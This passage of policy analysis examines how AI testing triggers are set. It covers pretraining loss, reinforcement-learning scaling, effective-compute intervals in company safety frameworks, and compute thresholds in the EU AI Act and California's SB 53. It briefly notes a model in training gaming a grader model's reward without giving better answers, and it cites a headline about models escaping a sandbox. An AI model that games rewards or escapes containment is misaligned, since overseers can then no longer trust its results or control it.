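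Several experiments from 2026 support them, at least for short training on mathematics. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its score on 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But the paper also concludes that sufficiently long training can modestly improve reasoning.

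To find where the improvement comes from, Zhang and colleagues let a base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 percent of the time. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers more strongly brought no consistent gain on these problems. So the trained model had learned which choices to make at a few important points, and the base model could do most of the rest.

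The best evidence of new ability comes from agents. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after three rounds of reinforcement learning, a model trained to search for information over many steps did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found no expansion on pure reasoning, but a small one (a net gain of four problems) on tasks where each search depended on the result of the last. It tested only one 7-billion-parameter model.

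*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers the explanation that a model can get better at simple steps and then combine them into solutions the base model lacked. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improves choices on tasks the base model can already do, and may create new behaviour on tasks slightly too hard for the base model.

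An ability that shows up once in 256 attempts can be much less dangerous than a reliable one, depending on how easily the user can check each attempt. Someone attacking a computer can often run each attempt and see whether it works, so even an unreliable base model may be dangerous. Someone seeking help with a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to check one answer, so they would gain much more from a model that is usually right. Reinforcement learning could therefore create a serious biological risk even if it only made existing abilities reliable.

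### Predicting the result from pretraining loss

Even if the base model does set the limit, a loss trigger works only if loss shows where that limit is. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, provide the best evidence that it can. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then on examples of reasoning about moves, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They fitted this law to the results:

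R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference value of C. The function f gives the score at C₀, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 after little reinforcement learning and −0.99 after much more. Models trained on more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter language model.

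So loss can be a good guide to how much a model stands to gain. But these models shared their data and training methods, and the law also depends on C. A threshold on L alone would work only if every developer did the same amount of reinforcement learning. Developers have good reason to do different amounts, since the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent for the 20-million-parameter chess model as the total budget grew.

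The chess results also bear on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. On easy puzzles, it mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves to which the model had given less than a 5 percent chance, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Because the base model had some chance of choosing those correct moves, someone who counts anything it might do as an existing ability could still call this elicitation.

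DeepSeek's early failures fit the idea that a weak base model limits later gains. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, whereas models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. But another 7-billion-parameter model, built for mathematics, reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for its instruction-tuned version. General loss might not have revealed the mathematical model's advantage, though loss on mathematical text would have been more likely to.

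### A post-training counterpart to loss

Pretraining loss is useful partly because developers can predict it from smaller runs. Khatri and colleagues looked for something similar in reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

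R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and B determines how steeply the pass rate rises. When C equals C_mid, the model has made half of its eventual gain. If B is 1, it has made 90 percent of the gain when C reaches nine times C_mid. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

The compute spent on reinforcement learning could serve as a trigger, and a developer would know it in advance. Khatri and colleagues say that it grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. But the same compute can lead to different results, as it did for Gopher and Chinchilla. In reinforcement learning, for example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the predicted performance ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found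 that performance forecasts in mathematics were reliable only up to about twice the compute used for fitting, and that forecasts in programming and planning were less consistent.

The held-out pass rate plays a role closer to that of loss in pretraining, because it measures a result and developers can follow it throughout a run. But it applies only to the chosen kind of problem, so a rising pass rate in mathematics would show little about virology. It also stops being informative once a model solves nearly all the problems. Each developer uses its own problem set, so a regulator would need a common one. The pass rate would then be a capability evaluation that the developer repeats during training, which could still work well for deciding when to run fuller and more expensive tests.

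The reward used in training would be a poor substitute. When a program can't check an answer, developers often have a second model score it, and the model in training can learn to get high scores without giving better answers. DeepSeek saw this kind of reward rise while performance on programming contests fell.

### Rules that assume pretraining drives progress

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that laws on advanced AI are losing their technical basis. Large pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy, so governments could identify the few companies able to carry them out and roughly predict what the resulting models could do. If progress comes from reasoning and other methods instead, more companies may reach the frontier and regulators will find them harder to track.

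Caputo finds two weak points in the wording of the EU's AI Act. Its compute threshold refers to the "cumulative compute" used for training, a phrase that covers what makes reasoning models capable only if it is read very broadly. The Act's duties apply to "models", but agents and other systems built around a model may become the larger source of risk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as covered, but Caputo expects officials to rely on the threshold in practice because they cannot examine every model.

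The argument is that pretraining has stalled and that capability can grow a great deal without more of it. The evidence for the first claim is mixed. In early 2025 Caputo cited reports that larger pretraining runs were disappointing, while acknowledging disagreement, but Claude Mythos Preview has since been cited as a sign that developers can again gain from building larger models. R1-Zero is enough to establish the second claim, which does not depend on the first.

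Ansari, writing in September 2026, found that the EU's Act, the American executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025, and the UK's emerging, non-binding code attach no duty to the computation a model uses when it answers. Ansari regards training thresholds as a useful first filter that cannot govern what happens after training, and rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use. None would be adequate against a state running its own model, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

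Replacing compute with pretraining loss would leave this gap open and create another, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. A count of training compute includes it, even if 3.75 percent is too little to cross most thresholds. Either kind of rule would need a separate trigger for retesting a model whose abilities may have changed. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviews after major changes such as new releases, along with continuous automated monitoring. A long run of reinforcement learning or distillation from a stronger model could count as a major change, and the developer would know about both. New agent software is harder to cover, because a customer may write it after the developer has finished testing.

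## Effective compute as a loss-based measure in company frameworks

AI companies have had to decide when to retest their models since they began publishing safety policies in 2023. No law or major company's policy appears to use a specific value of pretraining loss to trigger retesting. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists thresholds based on training compute, estimated risk, capabilities and harmful outcomes, and describes capability thresholds as the most common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, so one of the less familiar policies may contain a loss rule.

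The closest measure to a loss trigger in company frameworks is effective compute, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted to decide when to test their models. It is the amount of compute an older training method would have needed to produce a model as good as the new one. If "as good" means having the same loss, a rule based on effective compute is a loss trigger expressed in units of compute.

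### From loss to effective compute

The calculation starts with a reference method, meaning a fixed architecture, data mixture and training recipe. The company trains models of several sizes with it and fits a curve linking their loss L to their training compute C:

L = E + k / C^a

E is the lowest loss the method could reach, and k and a are fitted constants. If model size and data grow together in the best proportion, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an E of 1.69 and an a of about 0.154. Turning the equation round gives the compute at which the reference method would reach a given loss:

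C_eff = (k / (L − E))^(1/a)

Dividing the new model's effective compute by the old model's gives the rise, K, and k cancels out:

K = ((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/a)

Suppose the old model lies on the reference curve, with a loss of 1.94 nats after 6 × 10²³ operations. The company then trains a new model with an improved method, using 9 × 10²³ operations, and gets a loss of 1.90 nats. The gap between loss and E has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.21 nats, so K is (0.25/0.21)^6.5, or about 3.1. The reference method would have needed about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach the same loss. Extra compute contributed a factor of 1.5, and the better method contributed the remaining factor of 2.1, which a rule based on raw compute would miss.

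Effective compute suits a single company better than it would suit a regulator. The company can measure the models it is comparing on the same text and correct for any change of tokenizer, which avoids many of the difficulties of comparing models from rival developers. Managers can also understand a multiple such as "three times the compute" more easily than a difference in loss such as "0.04 nats".

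### How errors grow in the conversion

The exponent 1/a is about 6.5, so a small error in loss becomes a large error in effective compute. When the gap is 0.25 nats, an error of 0.01 nats changes the effective compute estimate by a factor of about 1.3, and an error of 0.05 nats changes it by a factor of about 4.3. The same error has a larger effect as models improve. At a gap of 0.10 nats, which by the same formula takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach, an error of 0.01 nats changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.

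The table converts the three companies' testing intervals into falls in loss.

| | Twofold rise | Fourfold rise | Sixfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that used it | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| Fall in loss, starting from a gap of 0.25 nats | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Fall in loss, starting from a gap of 0.10 nats | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.024 |

Random error matters least, because a company can average loss over millions of tokens. The estimate of E, the loss floor, matters more. Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit puts Chinchilla only 0.16 nats above the floor. A further fall of 0.04 nats would then correspond to about a fivefold rise in effective compute, compared with a 3.1-fold rise under the original formula. A rule requiring new tests after a fourfold rise would therefore be triggered under the re-fit but not under the original formula.

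Changing the training data can also distort the result, because a model is better at predicting text that resembles its training data. A company that made its data mixture more like its test text could record a large rise in effective compute without a matching rise in ability.

Measurements taken during a training run have a further bias. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that a checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore has a higher loss than a model whose training schedule was planned to end at that point. A company that compared such a checkpoint with a finished model would underestimate the checkpoint's effective compute, and the trigger would fire late.

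### Estimating algorithmic progress

Researchers use the same reasoning to estimate how fast training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, fits a scaling law to results from more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on standard texts. In this law, each parameter and training token counts for more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

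That range is wide for planning safety tests. A company that kept its compute budget fixed and improved its methods at the central rate would pass a fourfold threshold after 16 months. The ends of the interval give 10 and 28 months.

A single rate also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. That holds only if the old and new methods have the same exponent. If the reference method's gap falls as C^(−a₁) and the new method's as C^(−a₂), then

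C_eff / C ∝ C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

When a₂ is larger than a₁, the saving grows with the size of the training run. With exponents of 0.140 and 0.154, for example, the saving grows by about 26 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data is an example, since following it saves a larger share of compute on larger models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that such effects explain most of the measured progress. They removed well-known improvements one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. With larger experiments and published results, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 6,900 times. Most of it came from replacing LSTMs,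 an older design that reads text in order, with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. For small models, progress was much slower than the single rate suggests.

The efficiency gain from a new method depends on the scale at which a company measures it and on the method used for comparison. A developer that measured the gain only in small runs, then multiplied its planned compute by that gain, could underestimate the full-size model's effective compute. Measuring the finished model's loss avoids this problem, but the developer then has to extend the old method's curve of loss against compute far beyond the largest model it trained with that method. Few companies would pay for a very large training run with an outdated method to check the extended curve.

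### Two, four and six times

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies in September. The policy defined "scaling" as any broad increase in capability, whether from more compute or better algorithms, so raw compute would have measured only part of it. Anthropic promised tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute. Three months later, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised OpenAI for checking twice as often as Anthropic, although OpenAI's draft did not define effective compute.

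Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024 and aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute. Google defined effective compute as a measure that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. It roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to increase model size and data equally, which would multiply each by √6, or about 2.4.

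An interval between tests is safe only if the tests can detect danger early enough. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D, and tests can detect that it is getting close once its effective compute reaches D/6. In the worst case, the company tests just before that point and finds nothing. If it tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, the next round comes at about two thirds of D, which leaves a margin of 1.5 times. If it tests at every sixfold rise, the next round comes at about D, which leaves almost no margin.

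Anthropic's first policy combined a fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer, while Google planned for a sixfold interval and a sixfold buffer. At a gap of 0.25, an error of 0.01 nats would use up most of Anthropic's margin, and Google would have needed tests that gave warning earlier than its stated minimum. At a gap of 0.10, the same error would exceed Anthropic's margin too.

The buffer was also hard to establish because it required predicting which dangerous abilities a further sixfold rise in effective compute would bring, a problem that more precise measurements of loss would not have solved. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to show a sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal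 while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

### The calendar as a second trigger

Anthropic and Google both added a time limit between tests, because effective compute at the end of pretraining does not include later improvements. Google planned to test after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic also started with three months, but in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the limit to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality attempts to bring out a model's abilities.

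Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says the company used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning, better prompts and agent software. Six months is a crude substitute for such a metric. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly allowed for later training by counting abilities that a model could gain through post-training for less than 1 percent of its total training cost. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero would have exceeded that limit.

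The 2025 version kept the fourfold rule but made it part of a preliminary check. Anthropic would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing, meaning a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. If so, full testing would follow, ideally within about a month. A developer can track loss continuously during pretraining, but a threshold has no effect until someone checks the model against it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the company for promising to make the first check only "routinely", and says a firm promise of full tests at least every six months would have been better.

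Anthropic also moved away from loss on general text and planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, relevant to the dangers it was worried about. This resembles measuring loss on expert text, but the definition referred to performance on "relevant task(s)", which could mean loss or test scores. Anthropic called the choice an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

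The same policy contained a stricter rule that comes closest to a raw loss trigger. If one of Anthropic's models needed stronger security that was not yet in place, the company would not train another model of equal or greater capability. It would monitor any new model during pretraining and pause when its effective compute matched the existing model's. If effective compute is calculated from loss on a common text, the ratio K is at least 1 exactly when the new model's loss is no higher than the old one's. The company therefore doesn't need to estimate the scaling law's E or exponent to apply the rule, although changes in data can still make the comparison misleading.

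### How the companies dropped the intervals

Google was the first company to remove its testing interval. It had hoped to implement the original framework by early 2025, but that February Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the sixfold rule with a plan to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that showed an exceptional increase in capability. It gave no reason for the change.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases. After later post-training runs, Google checks whether capability has increased materially. It considers the model's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks, and may run short versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. This check covers reinforcement learning, which the sixfold rule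 would largely have missed, but Google decides what counts as a material increase.

OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists twelve changes from the draft, but not this one. It does describe a development that made the rule less useful. Advances in reasoning could now unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so OpenAI was releasing better models more often. OpenAI decided to rely on automated tests that it could run before each release, backed by slower expert studies. It must test every frontier model meant for external release, as well as distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. It may also test a checkpoint during development if it forecasts a severe risk.

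Unlike its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, depends on raw compute thresholds set by law.

Anthropic kept effective compute the longest, but rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not use a multiple of effective compute to set when risk reports and analyses are due. It calls for a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

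Anthropic attributes the broader rewrite to competition. It argues that the world could become less safe if one company paused while others with weaker protections carried on. This is a reason not to promise a unilateral pause, but it does not explain why Anthropic gave up a numerical rule for when to test. Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

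### What the companies' experience means for a loss trigger

When progress is steady, a fixed schedule can serve much the same purpose as an effective-compute threshold. Anthropic's current policy describes a hypothetical year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so a report every six months would come slightly sooner than the old rule required.

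A loss-based trigger and a calendar would require tests at different times if progress sped up. In the same illustration, doubling the rate of progress means effective compute rises 81-fold in a year, or ninefold in six months. A fourfold rule would then require a test about every four months, and a twofold rule about every two. The calendar would stay the same unless the company chose to report early. Anthropic's separate rule for significantly more capable models should help, but it depends on the company recognising the change. A loss-based trigger would therefore be most valuable when pretraining accelerates, and would add little to a calendar at other times.

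A number also makes failures easier to identify. Because the policy had set a date, Anthropic could report that its tests were three days late, whereas nobody can identify the day on which a model became "significantly more capable". GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reviewed the 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and it worries that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

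Outsiders still had to trust the company when it used effective compute, because the company chose the test text, the reference method and the curve. A government that wanted to use the measure would have to fix these choices in advance or require developers to disclose them, and decide who updates the curve as methods change. For its own purposes, a company could more simply compare a new model's loss with its predecessor's on the same text, and use the result to trigger an early round of tests during pretraining.

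## Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers kept using raw training compute while companies adopted effective compute and then dropped it. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California's and New York's are 10²⁶. Based on Heim and Koessler's figure for an Nvidia A100 chip, about a thousand A100s running at full rated speed for a year would reach 10²⁵ operations, and about ten thousand would reach 10²⁶. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so they need more chips, although newer chips are several times faster.

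### Europe's presumption at 10²⁵

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to establish in advance, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to meet the test if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

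A company can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which Article 52 requires within two weeks of the company learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The company may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An annex requires it to consider the size of the model and its dataset, benchmark results, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute.

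Recital 111 of the Act counts compute from all activities meant to improve a model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines also allow estimates of compute to be off by up to 30 percent. Matching that tolerance with loss would require much finer measurement, because at Chinchilla's distance from the loss floor, a 30 percent difference in compute corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 0.01 nats.

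Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data does little to account for distillation. The recital mentions that compute, but not the compute used to train the teacher model that generated the data. DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations to generate the training examples for its smaller models, about a ten-thousandth of what had been used to train the teacher.

### American lines at 10²⁶

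President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American training-compute threshold. A company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, had to notify the federal government, report how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law since.

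California acted on its own with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A "frontier model" under this law is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original run. What a developer owes depends on its revenue as well as the model's compute:

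| Developer and model | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Any developer, for a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish basic facts about the model at release; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, for a model above 10²⁶ operations | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments and the role of outside testers at release; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
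| Any developer, for a model below 10²⁶ operations | None of these duties, though the law encourages incident reports |

Only developers in the second row face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

The compute threshold therefore applies to individual models as well as companies. A company with one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", but it has to publish release reports and report incidents only for models above that threshold. Whistleblower protection is broader, covering safety staff at such a company who warn the authorities about catastrophic risk from any of its general-purpose models, regardless of training compute.

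Legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

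New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws, including Illinois's SB 315, deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a leading developer's proposal that Congress write the three state laws into federal law and then override state law.

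### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler support using compute as a first filter because it reflects how much a developer spends, as well as because it is available early and outsiders can check it. Any company that trains above 10²⁶ operations has spent heavily on chips, so a compute threshold exempts most small firms without requiring a legal definition of a small firm. The California Legislature had the same aim and wrote in its findings of tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

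SB 53 also lists what the Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the definitions. Three items on the list favor compute: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. If the law used loss instead, a developer could not be sure before training whether it would apply, because the developer could only predict the model's loss. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the loss unless the state chose the test text and gave somebody access to the model.

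California's law makes little use of the fact that developers can estimate training compute in advance. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, but its report on a new model is due only when it releases the model. By then it could have measured the model's loss and run a full set of capability evaluations. The EU's notification rule can apply before training starts, so it depends much more on a measure that companies can plan in advance.

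### Objections and replies

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, published the best-known critique of these laws in 2024. In Heim and Koessler's summary, she doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and expects compute thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

They reply to the first point that a first filter only has to select models for a closer look, and that if a compute threshold triggers precautions directly, regulators should be able to lift them once they prove unnecessary. This is a good answer to false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some tests and paperwork, and in Europe can contest the presumption. It does not help with misses, because the filter does not select dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate such models is a partial remedy if officials notice them, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

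Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold becomes less meaningful over time, but they expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to update it. They see reasons to move it in either direction. Regulators might lower it because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. They might raise it because cheaper chips bring smaller companies above it, and because experience may show that models just above it are fairly safe.

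Both problems can occur at once. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier by then, while an efficient developer may build a frontier model without crossing the threshold. The paper also considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A threshold set at a tenth of that run's compute would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer could not be sure in advance where the threshold would be, and a model as dangerous as last year's leaders could escape it because someone else had since trained a larger one.

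Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, whereas the EU and California also count later training. Heim and Koessler argue that scaling laws describe pretraining compute, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent more compute (14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that recounting after each round of fine-tuning is impractical. However, their paper also cites estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

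The growth of reinforcement learning has strengthened the case for counting all training compute, as lawmakers do. For example, if a model with 300 billion active parameters learns from 30 trillion tokens, pretraining takes about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. If the developer then uses the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶ and SB 53 applies. It would not apply under Heim and Koessler's count, which leaves out reinforcement learning. Counting all training compute still misses capability gains that take little compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, was produced with less than 4 percent of the compute used for its pretraining.

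A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stop just short of it, a worry that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* attributes to some observers. Heim and Koessler argue that evasion is self-defeating because less compute means a weaker model, but that holds only while a company's methods stay the same. A company with improving methods can stay below the threshold and still release a better model each time, even if it is not trying to evade the rule.

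Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at such a law. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models. According to the law's own findings, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

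*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by experts whom Newsom commissioned in between, takes a middle position. It considers compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also advises lawmakers to provide for changing both the measure and its value. California's annual review could lead to a recommendation for such a change, but because the attorney general lost the power to adjust the definitions, any change has to go through the full legislative process, which is slow compared with the time between new models.

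### Frontier models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, some with much less. These models included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a Chinese-language report of the statement, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

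Anthropic had said something similar in early 2025. According to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. This made it reasonable to expect that the next year's leading Claude models would all be above the threshold.

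The 2026 figure appears to match what California counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Anthropic did not say which models were above 10²⁶ and which were below. One commenter on the same page guesses that several versions of Claude Opus were below it and that Mythos and Fable, the strongest models, were above it.

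A count of models can exaggerate the problem, since it gives a small, cheap Claude model the same weight as a flagship. If the commenter is right, California's threshold still covers the Claude models that matter most. But McCandlish also admits that some of the models below the threshold were at the frontier when they came out, which is a more serious problem. SB 53 did not require a safety report on those models or reports of incidents involving them, even though Anthropic earns far more than $500 million a year. Anthropic publishes a good deal about its models anyway, so the immediate loss of information may be small, but a transparency law is supposed to secure that information from companies that would rather not publish it.

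The disclosure also weakens one of Heim and Koessler's replies. They expected the link between compute and capability to loosen gradually, leaving time for updates. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 became law that September. Within about a year of its enactment, at least one leading developer was advancing the frontier with training compute below the 10²⁶ threshold, and California had not yet completed its first annual review.

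If Anthropic's better methods made its models better at predicting text, a loss threshold would have registered the improvement and a compute threshold could not. But pretraining loss would also have missed any gains from more efficient reinforcement learning, and McCandlish's statement doesn't separate the gains made in pretraining from those made in later stages. Anthropic evidently sees some promise in loss as a measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on the same day as McCandlish's statement, includes the company's pretraining loss curve and discusses using loss to pace AI development. McCandlish suggests looking beyond the size of a single training run to a model's actual capabilities and to how much AI is accelerating research.

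### The dispute over a 10²⁵ line

Anthropic describes the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point that it accepted when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, which would lower the American threshold to the European one. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

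The proposal reached Congress in a draft bill that leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices as a translation of its policy ideas into legal language (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Safety advocates attacked the draft for other reasons, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

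David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute threshold. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November, he added that 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used to train leading models, and that compliance costs would give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

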